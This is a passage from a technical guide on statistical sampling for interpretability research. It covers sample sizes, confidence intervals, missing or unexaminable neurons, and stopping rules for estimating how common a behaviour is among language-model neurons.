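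When the prevalence $p$ is small, estimating it with a margin of error of half its value takes about $15/p$ neurons, or 1,500 at 1% and 15,000 at 0.1%. In both cases the sample contains about 15 neurons with the behaviour. For a rare behaviour, the precision depends much more on this count than on the total number of labels.

These figures are for one prevalence in one population. If the paper will report four bands of layers separately, each to within 5 points, each band needs its own sample of about 385 neurons. Spreading 385 neurons evenly over the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B gives about 12 per layer, so the estimate for a single layer has a margin of error of 28 points when the prevalence is 50%. A sample from only a few layers also needs to be larger, by a factor equal to the design effect.

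### Why the size of the model barely matters

The formula doesn't include the number of neurons in the model. If 35% of neurons show a behaviour, a random draw has a 35% chance of picking one that does, whether the model has 100,000 neurons or 100 million. The number of positives among 385 draws therefore varies by about the same amount in both models. Elhage and colleagues looked at 60 neurons in their largest model, only one in 35,000, but a sample of 60 would give nearly the same margin of error in a model a hundredth of the size.

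Population size matters slightly because the researcher never draws the same neuron twice. After labelling 385 neurons in a layer of 3,000, the researcher knows the labels of 13% of the population, and only the other 87% remain uncertain. The *finite population correction* allows for this. It multiplies the standard error by roughly $\sqrt{1-n/N}$, where $N$ is the population size, and it reduces the required sample to

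$$n=\frac{n_0}{1+(n_0-1)/N}$$

| Population | Neurons | Sample for ±5 points at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A one-layer model | 512 | 220 |
| One small layer | 3,000 | 341 |
| One layer of Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 375 |
| All of Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | 385 |
| A 64-layer model | 2.1 million | 385 |

The finite population correction narrows the interval by only 2.5% when the sample is a twentieth of the population, but by 29% when it is half. It is worth using for a single layer or a very small model. If there are 512 neurons, labelling all of them takes little more than twice the work of labelling 220 and removes sampling error. Israel recommends a full count for populations of about 200 or fewer.

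The correction applies only to a claim about the neurons on the list, not to one about other models or other random seeds.

### Four kinds of interval

The sample-size formula comes from the textbook interval for a proportion, which statisticians call the Wald interval. If $x$ of $n$ neurons show the behaviour and $\hat p=x/n$, it is

$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The normal approximation is good enough for planning, but poor for reporting small counts. With no positives, the margin of error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would wrongly suggest that the researcher had proved the behaviour doesn't exist. With 3 positives in 300, the interval runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, though a proportion can't be negative.

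Even with a large sample, a nominal 95% Wald interval can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains a true value of 0.5%. The rate rises to 94.5% at a sample size of 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one positive, for which the interval's upper limit is just above 0.5% at 591 and just below it at 592. About 15% of samples of size 592 contain exactly one positive.

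Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a milder version of the problem by simulation. They studied language models' accuracy on small benchmarks, but the same mathematics applies to counts of neurons. With 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval's coverage was much closer to 95%.

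The *Wilson interval* contains every value of $p$ for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from that $p$ instead of from $\hat p$. Solving for the two ends gives

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

The Wilson interval never goes below zero or above one, and it has a sensible width even when the sample contains no positives ($x=0$). Alan Agresti and Brent Coull's shortcut, which adds two positives and two negatives to the data and then applies the Wald formula, gives nearly the same result in most cases.

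The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a value of $p$ only if, were that value true, the chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, or the chance of one at least as low, would be under 2.5%. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, and the actual coverage is usually higher. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" unless the guarantee is required.

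| Interval (95%) | 0 of 300 | 3 of 300 | 21 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.1% to 2.1% | 23% to 47% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.3% | 0.3% to 2.9% | 24% to 48% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.2% | 0.2% to 2.9% | 23% to 48% |

The binomial distribution treats each draw as independent of the others, as if the population were infinite. The *hypergeometric* distribution describes draws without replacement. If $M$ of the $N$ neurons show the behaviour, the chance of finding exactly $x$ in a sample of $n$ is

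$$\frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Accounting for the finite number of neurons makes no visible difference for all of Llama 3.1 8B, but it does for a layer of 512. Suppose 300 of the 512 neurons are labelled and 3 are positive. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.2% to 2.9%, or 1 to 15 neurons, even though the researcher has already found 3. Applying the same rule to hypergeometric probabilities gives 3 to 11 neurons, or 0.6% to 2.1%. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives a method whose intervals keep the coverage guarantee and have the smallest possible average size. The R package hyperMCI implements it.

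The Wilson interval is the sensible default when the sample is a small part of the population, but it can be unreliable when there are very few positives. Brown and colleagues show that its coverage can fall to about 84% when the true prevalence is near $0.18/n$, because a single positive then puts the lower limit above that prevalence. They propose a corrected lower limit for counts of one to three. With fewer than about five positives, Clopper-Pearson is a simpler choice, although they criticise it. The table suggests that its interval is only slightly wider in such cases, and a lower limit that is too high would overstate the minimum prevalence of a rare behaviour.

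In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(3, 300).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` computes the Wilson interval, and replacing `"wilson"` with `"exact"` gives the Clopper-Pearson interval. All four intervals assume that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. A researcher who checks the results while still sampling needs a different kind of interval.

### The Softmax Linear Units figures with intervals

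Elhage and colleagues printed percentages without intervals, but the counts can be worked out because each sample had 60 neurons. A baseline share of 35% is 21 neurons, with a 95% Wilson interval of 24% to 48%. From one sample of that size, it is hard to tell whether a quarter or nearly half of a model's neurons are interpretable by this test.

The paper's main claim is a comparison, though, and a comparison needs its own interval. For independent samples from models A and B, the usual formula is

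$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}}$$

In the 64-layer pair, 25 of 60 SoLU neurons and 20 of 60 baseline neurons passed, a difference of 8 percentage points with an interval from −9 to +26. This is also a Wald interval, but the counts are large enough that the choice of method hardly matters. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, applied to each model and then to the difference, gives about −9 to +25.

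The four smaller model sizes together have 240 neurons of each kind. If the shares are exactly 35% and 60%, the difference is 25 points, plus or minus about 9. Treating each group of 240 as one sample assumes that the prevalence is the same at all four sizes. If it isn't, the interval is still valid for the plain average of the four gaps, since each size contributes 60 neurons of each kind, but the gap at any one size may fall outside it. The interval also doesn't extend to a fifth size, as the 64-layer result illustrates.

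The 64-layer pair was separated from the others after the results were known, which could exaggerate the gap in the smaller models. Pooling all five sizes avoids this problem and gives a gap of about 22 percentage points, plus or minus 8. This is well above zero, so the conclusion that SoLU raised the share of neurons that pass this test still holds. Elhage and colleagues call the effect "real and persistent", citing the sample size and the consistency of the gap, and the calculations support that description for models of up to 40 layers.

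Two of their other findings are less secure. They write that the benefit weakens substantially at 64 layers. The gap there is 17 points smaller than the average for the other sizes, but the interval for this reduction runs from about −3 to +36 points, so the data don't quite exclude an equal gain at every size. The fall in the SoLU share, from about 60% to 42%, is better supported, with an interval of roughly 4 to 32 points. However, one would make this comparison, too, only after noticing the result.

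The 16-layer model with the rescaling step but no SoLU scored about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model. If that means 29 of 60 neurons, against 21 for the baseline and 36 for SoLU, neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The intervals are about −4 to +31 percentage points for its lead over the baseline and −6 to +29 for SoLU's lead over it. Elhage and colleagues say only that the rescaling step "may" provide some of the benefit, and a sample of 60 neurons can't support a much stronger claim.

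To measure the 64-layer gap to within 5 points, the study would have needed about 715 neurons from each model, nearly four times as many labels as estimating one prevalence requires. A difference has the sampling error of both estimates, so a researcher who wants to compare two models should choose the sample size for the difference from the start.

### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose that none of 300 randomly drawn neurons shows the behaviour. If the true prevalence is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives 0.99%, so a higher prevalence would produce at least one positive more than 95% of the time. For any reasonably large $n$ the limit is close to $3/n$, which is the *rule of three*. (The table's upper limits for 0 of 300 are a little higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.)

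*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting a series of operations without a death or complication. The rule also applies to a researcher who finds no deception neurons in a sample of 300, and it gives an upper limit of 1% on their prevalence. In Llama 3.1 8B, a prevalence just under that limit would still mean about 4,500 such neurons. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes a sample of 3,000 neurons with no positives.

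The upper limit can mislead people who use it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that putting 95% limits into later calculations to be conservative can backfire. The paper recommends stating what one already believes as a probability distribution and updating it with the data. For example, suppose earlier work suggests a prevalence around 0.2%, and the researcher gives this about as much weight as 500 labelled neurons. Labelling 300 more and finding no positives then lowers the estimate to about 0.13% and the upper limit to 0.37%. This method uses more of the available information, but the earlier work would usually concern other models. Prevalence can easily differ threefold between models, so 500 neurons may be far too much weight. It's safer to publish the limit from the sample alone first, and then the version with the prior.

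Some behaviours are too rare for random sampling to be any use. The nine hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues' regression selected from 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B don't strictly give a prevalence, but they show the scale of the problem. If exactly nine neurons qualify, a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one of them with a probability of

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1{,}000}{348{,}160}\right)^{9}\approx 2.6\%$$

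A sample would need about 26,000 neurons to have an even chance of including one with the behaviour. Even finding one wouldn't help much, because one positive in a sample of 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.1%, or 348 neurons, which is almost 40 times the true number.

### Sampling more where the behaviour is likely

Between these extremes, a researcher can *oversample* the neurons that a quick screen has flagged, as in the earlier example with a probe. The screen has to run on every neuron and predict the behaviour reasonably well. It could be a search through automatic descriptions or a count of how often each neuron fires on a fixed set of code passages.

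In the earlier example of a search for code neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 1% of neurons qualify, and the search finds 80% of them but also flags 3% of the rest. It flags about 17,290 neurons, of which 21% are code neurons, and rejects the other 441,460, of which 0.2% are. A simple random sample of 1,000 neurons would estimate the prevalence as 1%, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. Drawing 250 neurons from the flagged group and 750 from the rejected group, and weighting each group by its size, reduces the margin to just under 0.4 points. A simple random sample would need about 2,800 neurons to achieve the same margin.

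Giving three quarters of the labels to neurons that the screen rejected is close to the division that minimises the error under Neyman's rule, because the rejected group is 25 times as large as the flagged one. The flagged sample will contain about 53 code neurons and the rejected sample only one or two, but those one or two represent about 920 code neurons, a fifth of the total.

A researcher who labelled only the flagged neurons and counted the rest as negative would estimate that 0.8% of neurons are code neurons. This estimate is close only because the example assumes that the screen misses few code neurons, and labels from the flagged group can't test that assumption. If 1% of the rejected neurons were code neurons, the screen would have missed 4,400, more than it found, and the flagged sample would look the same.

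There is about a 21% chance that the 750 neurons sampled from the rejected group contain no positives. The estimate is then also 0.8%, but the researcher can now put a limit on what the screen missed. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% for the share of code neurons in the rejected group, or about 1,770 neurons. The paper should report this limit, because the ordinary standard error formula would include no uncertainty from the rejected group.

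If a screen flags only a few hundred neurons, the researcher can label all of them, so that sampling error comes only from the neurons the screen rejected. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* calls a group included in full a "take-all stratum" and recommends using one for highly skewed populations, such as one in which a few large units account for much of the total.

Even with a screen, sampling can't measure a behaviour as rare as nine neurons in a model. Suppose a screen flags 1,000 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, including all nine. The researcher labels those 1,000, then labels 3,000 from the rejected group and finds none that qualify. At the 95% confidence level, up to 0.1% of the rejected neurons, or about 350, could still qualify. Ruling out nine or more missed neurons at the same level would take about 98,000 labels. For a behaviour this rare, the researcher needs a test that a computer can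 apply to every neuron, or should claim only that such neurons exist.

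## Handling neurons that were drawn but cannot be examined

A researcher who works down a shuffled list of neurons will probably reach some *absent units*, which are neurons that were drawn but can't be examined because they don't exist, have no record or yield no usable evidence. For example, one neuron may have no page in the database, and another may make the judging model return an error every time. If the researcher replaces absent units with other neurons, and the absent units differ from the rest, the percentage no longer describes the population in the claim. The researcher should write down how to handle each kind of absence before labelling starts, because it's easy afterwards to pick the treatment that gives the more attractive percentage.

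### Sorting the absent neurons

Pollsters have the same problem with people who have moved, refuse to answer or never pick up the phone. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023), the code book of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, divides all sampled cases into completed interviews, eligible people without an interview, cases of unknown eligibility, and cases that are not eligible. Every case belongs to exactly one group. Earlier committees had compared more than two dozen classification schemes and found no two exactly alike. Businesses now have a guide of their own, AAPOR's *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025), and the categories need some adapting for neurons too:

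| What happened | Category | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The index is beyond the layer's width | Not eligible | Correct the frame, then continue down the list |
| The neuron exists but has no record | Eligible, not examined (or eligibility unknown, if the claim covers only live neurons) | Try to produce the record |
| The neuron is dead | Complete, with the label "no" (or not eligible, if the claim covers only live neurons) | Follow the choice declared beforehand |
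| Labelling failed | Eligible, not examined | Retry a fixed number of times |
| The label is undecided | Complete, without a clear answer | Keep it in the denominator and don't replace it |

A neuron whose index is beyond the layer's width isn't in the population, but the researcher should find out why the list contains it. The neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B run from N0 to N14335. If someone numbered them from 1, the list includes a nonexistent N14336 for each layer and omits N0. Discarding the nonexistent entries would still leave 32 real neurons, the N0 in each layer, with no chance of selection.

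That error is trivial, but similar ones can be larger and harder to notice. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the shared MLP in each layer is three times as wide as each of the 128 smaller MLPs. If a list gives all of them the shared MLP's 2,112 neurons, two thirds of its entries refer to neurons that don't exist. The researcher can discard those entries, because every real neuron still has the same chance of being drawn. If the list instead gives every MLP the smaller width of 704, every entry is a real neuron and no error appears, but the list omits 1,408 of the shared MLP's neurons in every layer.

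A neuron without a database record is still part of the population. If the model is open, it is usually best to create the missing record by running the model on the text used for the other neurons. If that text isn't public, the researcher can make new records for the whole sample, so that every neuron gets the same test. A neuron counts as missing only if no record can be produced.

If the claim covers all neurons, a dead neuron counts as a "no" rather than as missing, because the evidence is that it didn't fire on the stated text. If the claim covers only live neurons, a dead one is ineligible, and the researcher replaces it with the next neuron on the list. Where eligibility can change over time, AAPOR advises survey researchers to determine it as of a fixed "status day". The stated text serves the same purpose for neurons. A neuron that doesn't fire on the 20 million tokens counts as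 dead even if it later fires on one of the 600 test passages.

A trial run can prevent some failed labels. Chen had an open model with 8 billion parameters predict activations as numbers from 0 to 10. In a trial on 100 passages, 21 failed because at some position none of the 20 most likely tokens was a number. Chen then had the software return the 100 most likely tokens, and only 88 of the 11,590 passages in the full run failed. Chen dropped those passages rather than filling them with zeros, which would have counted as predictions of no activation. Every neuron or feature kept at least nine of its ten passages. Entering "no" for a failed label is the same mistake as filling in zeros, because it counts a software error as evidence against the behaviour.

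When only some of a neuron's passages are missing, the researcher can still apply the written rule for code neurons by treating each missing passage as "unclear". Suppose 37 of a neuron's 40 passages are usable and every band has at least four on code. If 33 passages are on code, the neuron meets the requirement of 32 whatever the missing three contain. If 28 are on code, it fails, and if 30 are, it is undecided.

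### When it is unclear whether a neuron counts

The same event can need different codes in different studies. If a letter comes back undelivered in a survey of named people, the researchers have lost track of someone who may still be eligible. In a survey of addresses, they would probably code the address as ineligible. A missing record is similarly ambiguous when the claim covers only live neurons, because the database's makers may have left out neurons that never fired, or they may have processed only some of the neurons.

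Suppose a researcher draws 300 neurons for a claim about live neurons, and finds that 240 are live, 30 are dead and 30 have no record. Let $I$ be the number of eligible neurons examined, $M$ the number known to be eligible but not examined, $U$ the number of unknown eligibility, and $e$ the estimated share of those that are eligible. Leaving out partial interviews, AAPOR's third response rate is

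$$\text{RR3}=\frac{I}{I+M+eU}$$

Among the 270 neurons with records, 240 are live. If the same proportion of the 30 without records are live, $e$ is 0.89 and the response rate is 90%. The rate is 89%, its minimum, if all 30 are live, and 100% if all are dead. AAPOR considers the statement "the response rate is X" unacceptable because readers can't tell which of these rates the researcher calculated. It also forbids choosing $e$ to raise the rate, and recommends treating cases that remain unclear as eligible or possibly eligible.

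Even a correctly calculated rate does not directly measure bias, which depends on whether the 10% of neurons that were not examined behave like the others. If they don't, the estimate may be badly wrong. The rate matters mainly because it limits how much error the missing neurons can cause.

### How patchy records can be

Chen's search of Neuronpedia is a real example of patchy records. Of the 1,200 Gemma 2 2B features (learned features, not neurons) with indices 0 to 1,199, Chen found stored scoring runs for only 12. Those 12 had 27 runs in total, dated from August 2025 to March 2026, and the paper lists the small number of features among its limitations. Chen found only one autoencoder in the database with stored runs at scale.

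Suppose only 12 of the 1,200 features have stored scores, and 9 of those are above the pass mark. From the data alone, the share of all features with a good description could be anything from 0.75%, if all the others fail, to 99.75%, if they all pass. A researcher who reported 75% would be assuming that the other 1,188 pass at the same rate. It would be better to draw a few hundred of the 1,200 at random and score them.

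The 12 features may have runs because someone found them interesting or was testing the software on whatever was at hand. If they were chosen because they seemed interesting, a high share of good descriptions would be unsurprising. The same doubt applies to any neuron database that adds records on request. If people request records of neurons that seem to respond to code, code neurons will be overrepresented.

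### What substitution does to the sample

*Substitution* means examining another neuron in place of one that was drawn but cannot be examined. It changes the inclusion probabilities, often greatly. Suppose a database has records for neurons N0 to N49 of a layer and from N1000 onwards, and a researcher who draws a missing neuron takes the next one that has a record. Drawing any neuron from N50 to N999 then leads to N1000, so N1000 is 951 times as likely to enter the sample as N1001.

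If the researcher knows where the gaps are, weighting can correct this imbalance among the recorded neurons, but it cannot make up for the loss of the 950 neurons in the gap.

Replacing the neuron with a similar-looking one is worse, because somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and a researcher looking for code neurons may find some resemblances more convincing than others. AAPOR's main objection to substitution is that the substitute's selection probability is unknown. It allows the practice but requires researchers to publish their substitution rules, report the number and nature of the substitutions, and account for every replaced case. For example, if a household refuses, nobody is home at the first substitute, and the second substitute gives an interview, the researchers must report one refusal, one non-contact and one interview.

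PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, also substitutes by similarity, but under stricter rules. According to the OECD, which runs the test, each selected school has two designated replacements, which are the schools most similar to it. At least 85% of the schools first selected, weighted by their number of 15-year-olds, must agree to take part, but a country whose initial rate is between 65% and 85% can still reach an acceptable rate by using replacements. *Methodology and Technical Notes*, from the US education statistics agency NCES, adds that replacements are chosen during sampling, before any school has refused. A school counts as taking part only if more than 33% of its sampled eligible students respond.

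Naming the replacements early prevents anyone from choosing them to suit the result. A neuron study could do this by matching each drawn neuron in advance with two others in the same layer that fire about equally often. This helps if a neuron's absence from the database is related to the behaviour only through its layer and firing rate. But if the database leaves out all rarely firing neurons, the method fails for them because their closest matches have no records either.

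The thresholds are harder to apply to neurons. The OECD considers nonresponse bias likely to have been negligible in countries that met its standards, and typically smaller than the sampling error. I know of no comparable evidence for neurons. If 85% of 200 drawn neurons can be examined, the other 30 could move the prevalence anywhere within a range of 15 percentage points. At a prevalence of 15%, the margin of sampling error is only 5 points either side.

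### Continuing down the shuffled list

When a neuron study needs replacements, the shuffled list can supply them without anyone having to choose:

1. Record why the neuron is absent, and leave its entry in the log.
2. Take the next unused neuron in the same stratum on the shuffled list, whatever it turns out to be.
3. If that neuron is absent too, record it and continue.
4. Report how many neurons the study drew and how many it examined in each stratum, with a count for each reason for absence.

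Environmental scientists have long used a similar procedure. In many surveys of streams, lakes or forests, they cannot visit some sites because the route is dangerous or the landowner refuses entry. Stevens and Olsen, in *Spatially Balanced Sampling of Natural Resources*, report that such surveys can lose half or more of their potential sites this way, and that surveyors rarely have a good estimate of the loss in advance.

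Their method spreads the sample evenly over a map and orders the sites so that any consecutive run, such as the first 20 or the first 50, is also well spread out. Field teams can therefore work through the list until they have enough usable sites. In its training slides, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises surveys that need $n$ sites to draw $2n$ and use them in the fixed order. Neurons have no map, so an ordinary shuffle within each stratum is enough.

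Stevens and Olsen describe how this worked in surveys of rivers in Indiana. In 1999 the state had a list of 128 sites for the Lower Wabash basin, including a full set of spares. The team needed to evaluate only the first 91. Eleven of those were outside the target population of permanently flowing streams, nine were inaccessible, and 71 supplied water samples. Two years earlier, a survey of the Great Miami basin without spares had started with 40 sites and ended with 19.

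The inclusion probabilities have to reflect how far down the list the researcher went. Suppose a study wants 10 examined neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and half of one layer's neurons have no record. The researcher goes through 20 entries to get 10 neurons, so each neuron in that layer had a chance of 20 in 14,336 instead of 10 in 14,336. Weighting the examined neurons by the inverse gives

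$$10\times\frac{14{,}336}{20}=7{,}168$$

which is an estimate of how many neurons in the layer have records. Stevens and Olsen tested this kind of estimate by simulation on maps where 20% of the area was inaccessible, and the average estimates of the accessible share were between 79.7% and 80.1%.

The calculation is accurate, but only for the 7,168 neurons with records. To extend it to all 14,336, the researcher must assume that the other half behaves the same way. An estimate for the whole model should still weight every layer by its full size, including the neurons without records.

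### Why replacement doesn't remove the bias

In a hypothetical layer of 10,000 neurons, 1,000 are code neurons, so the true prevalence is 10%. Because people have asked for records of neurons that looked interesting, 80% of the code neurons have records but only 40% of the others do. Code neurons therefore make up 800 of the 4,400 recorded neurons, or 18.2%.

A random draw of 200 neurons will include about 88 with records, and on average 18.2% of those are code neurons. If the researcher follows the procedure above and continues down the list until 200 neurons have records, the estimate will still be about 18.2%, which is wrong. The margin of error will fall from about 8 points to 5, making the wrong estimate look more reliable.

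Stevens and Olsen say that replacing inaccessible sites doesn't eliminate nonresponse, or the bias in conclusions about inaccessible places. In the Indiana surveys, almost all the inaccessible sites were ones where a landowner had refused access. If owners of polluted streams refuse more often, the rivers will look cleaner than they are, however many spare sites the team uses. Stevens and Olsen defend replacement because it lets investigators get as many samples as their budget allows. That is a good reason to replace neurons too, as long as nobody assumes that doing so removes the bias.

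### How far off the estimate could be

The researcher can put bounds on the effect of absent neurons in the same way as for undecided labels. Suppose a study draws 200 neurons, examines 180 and finds that 27 show the behaviour. The share of examined neurons is 27/180, or 15%. If none of the 20 absent neurons shows the behaviour, the share of drawn neurons is

$$\frac{27}{200}=13.5\%$$

and if all of them do, it is

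$$\frac{27+20}{200}=23.5\%$$

The range is 10 points wide because 10% of the drawn neurons could not be examined. Most of it lies above 15% because, when a behaviour is uncommon, assuming that all the missing neurons have it shifts the estimate more than assuming that none do.

These bounds describe only the 200 neurons in the sample, so the researcher must also account for sampling error to make a claim about the whole model. A cautious range runs from the lower end of the Wilson interval for 27 out of 200 to the upper end of the interval for 47 out of 200, or 9.4% to 29.8%. The interval for the 180 examined neurons alone is 10.5% to 20.9%, but it is valid for the whole model only if the 20 unexamined neurons are like the examined ones.

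The extremes may be implausible, so it helps to say what they would require. For the share in the sample to reach 20%, 13 of the 20 absent neurons (65%) would have to show the behaviour, which is more than four times the rate among the examined neurons. Such a high rate is unlikely if the records are missing because a download failed at random, but much more believable if the database leaves out the kind of neuron that the study is looking for.

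Replacing neurons that cannot be examined doesn't narrow the bounds. Suppose the researcher continues down the list until 200 neurons have been examined, which takes 222 draws, and 30 show the behaviour. The share of examined neurons that show it is still 15%, and the bounds are 30/222 and 52/222, or 13.5% and 23.4%.

Trying to recover the absent neurons' records is a better use of effort than drawing replacements. Survey researchers sometimes take a random subsample of the people who didn't respond and try harder to reach them, and AAPOR has separate rules for this design. In the example, the researcher could pick 10 of the 20 absent neurons at random and compute their records from scratch. If two of the 10 show the behaviour, each counts for two absent neurons, and the estimate becomes $(27+4)/200=15.5\%$. Adding 20 replacements from the list would take twice as many labels, and the researcher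 would still have to guess how common the behaviour is among the absent neurons.

### Counting every missing unit against the claim

Election officials can't ignore a missing ballot, because it might have been a vote for the loser. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they examine randomly drawn paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get strong enough evidence, they count all the ballots by hand. If the reported result is wrong, the audit has a guaranteed minimum chance of leading to that full count.

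Election auditors draw ballots using a *manifest*, a list of the containers and the number of ballots in each. Suppose the random number 17,256 corresponds to the 142nd ballot in the 89th container, but the container holds only 140. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, propose that the auditors treat the missing ballot as if they had found it and it showed whatever would hurt the reported result most. In an audit that tallies the votes on the drawn ballots, they count it as a valid vote for every losing candidate.

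Bañuelos and Stark prove that the guarantee holds even if the manifest is wrong, provided the auditors treat every ballot they draw and can't find as a vote for the losers. The auditors don't have to treat all the ballots missing from the manifest this way. If officials know that voters cast 23,000 ballots but the manifest lists only 22,371, the auditors add 629 imaginary ballots to the list and draw from all 23,000. Any imaginary ballot they draw counts against the result. When the manifest lists more ballots than voters cast, Bañuelos and Stark recommend an investigation, since that may be a sign of fraud. *MERGE* (2024), a proposal for voting at remote locations, adopts the same rule for paper ballots that arrive late or get lost in the mail.

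The argument covers a list that numbers neurons from 1 instead of 0. For each layer, such a list includes a nonexistent neuron, N14336, and omits a real one, N0. Counting a drawn N14336 as the worst case has at least as much effect as drawing N0 would have had, whatever N0 does. Correcting the list is still easier, but the rule is useful when nobody can work out which entries are wrong.

The worst case depends on the claim. If the claim is that at least 10% of neurons fire mainly on code, a neuron that can't be examined should count as "no". If the claim is that fewer than 1% are deception neurons, it should count as "yes". When the behaviour is rare, this can raise the upper limit on its prevalence considerably. Suppose a researcher draws 300 neurons, finds no deception neurons among the 296 examined and can't examine the other four. Leaving those four out gives an upper limit of about 1.0%,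 at 95% confidence. Counting them as deception neurons gives about 3.0%. Because a few missing records can triple the limit, a study of this kind should make every effort to recover them.

### Matching the practice to the study

| Practice | Treatment of a missing unit | Neuron studies it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome codes (AAPOR) | Classify it and report response rates | Any study, above all one that relies on a public database |
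| Named replacements with a minimum participation rate (OECD) | Use a similar unit chosen in advance | Samples of whole layers or whole models |
| Ordered spare sites (Stevens and Olsen) | Continue down a random list | Estimates for one model where absence seems unrelated to the behaviour |
| Worst-case counting (Bañuelos and Stark) | Count it against the claim | Upper or lower limits on a rare or dangerous behaviour |

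PISA's approach suits layers and models better than single neurons, because layers and models, like schools, are groups that can drop out as a whole. Suppose a study needs transcoders and samples six layers, but one of them has no transcoder. There may be only a few other layers to choose from, and a neighbouring layer named beforehand is probably a closer match than a random one. The study should also state how many of the original layers it must keep for the estimate to be worth publishing.

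For an estimate in one open model, I'd use both the outcome codes and the shuffled list, and report the worst-case bounds beside the percentage, since they take a minute to calculate. If the bounds are too wide to support the claim, I'd recover some of the missing records before labelling any more neurons.

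## Fixing when to stop

Suppose a researcher reports one code neuron among 20 inspected. If the plan was to label 20 neurons, 1/20 is a fair estimate of the prevalence. If the researcher stopped because the 20th neuron was the first hit, the same numbers come from a procedure that always ends on a positive, and that procedure overstates the prevalence on average. Readers therefore need to know why the inspection ended. (Continuing down the list to make up for absent neurons is harmless in this respect, because the labels play no part in the decision to continue.)

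### Stopping at the first positive

Take a behaviour with a true prevalence $p$ of 5%. A researcher inspects random neurons until one shows the behaviour, then reports one divided by the number inspected. The average report is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,(1-p)^{n-1}p=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}\approx 15.8\%$$

which is more than three times the truth. One study in 20 finds a positive on the first neuron and reports 100%. About 62% of studies stop before the 20th neuron, so they report more than 5%. Giving up after 50 neurons and reporting zero barely helps, since the average is still almost 16%.

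Stopping at the first positive in some layers but not others can create a false difference between them. Suppose 5% of the neurons in each of a model's 32 layers are code neurons. The researcher expects to find them in the first 16 layers, so inspects neurons in each of those until one turns up, but labels exactly 20 neurons in each of the other 16. Both halves average about 20 neurons per layer, yet the layers' estimated percentages average 16% in the first half and 5% in the second. Dividing the first half's 16 positives by all the neurons inspected there gives about 5.3%, close to the true 5%, but a chart of the separate layers would still show the false difference.

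Stopping once the estimate seems precise enough can also give a wrong result. At a prevalence of 5%, a researcher who checks the Wald interval after 20 neurons has a 36% chance of seeing no positives. The margin of error is then zero, so the researcher would stop and report 0%.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of neurons in advance, using the usual sample-size formula, and calculate nothing until all of them are labelled. The other valid methods allow the stopping point to depend on the data, but they require a different calculation or give a wider interval.

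### Stopping after a fixed number of positives

In *inverse sampling*, the researcher inspects neurons until finding $k$ positives, with $k$ fixed in advance. The method comes from counting blood cells. *Nature* published a note on it, *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945), which describes the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's technique of counting cells on a slide until reaching a fixed number. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that if the $k$-th positive is the $n$-th neuron, an unbiased estimate of the prevalence is

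$$\hat p=\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

The last neuron is positive by design, so it carries no information about the prevalence, and the formula leaves it out of both counts. For the proof, multiply the estimate by the probability of each $n$ and add up:

$$\sum_{n\ge k}\frac{k-1}{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k-1}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}=p\sum_{n\ge k}\binom{n-2}{k-2}p^{k-1}(1-p)^{n-k}=p$$

The last sum equals 1 because it adds the probabilities of every point at which the $(k-1)$-th positive could arrive. The formula works only when $k$ is at least 2. With $k=1$, it gives 0/0 if the first neuron is positive and zero otherwise.

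If the tenth positive is the 200th neuron sampled, the estimate is 9/199, or 4.5%, instead of the raw 5%. Haldane's approximate variance for $k$ positives in $n$ neurons, $k(n-k)/\bigl(n^2(n-1)\bigr)$, gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The error relative to the prevalence is roughly $1/\sqrt k$ for any uncommon behaviour, so inverse sampling suits a researcher who has no idea whether the answer is 5% or 0.5%.

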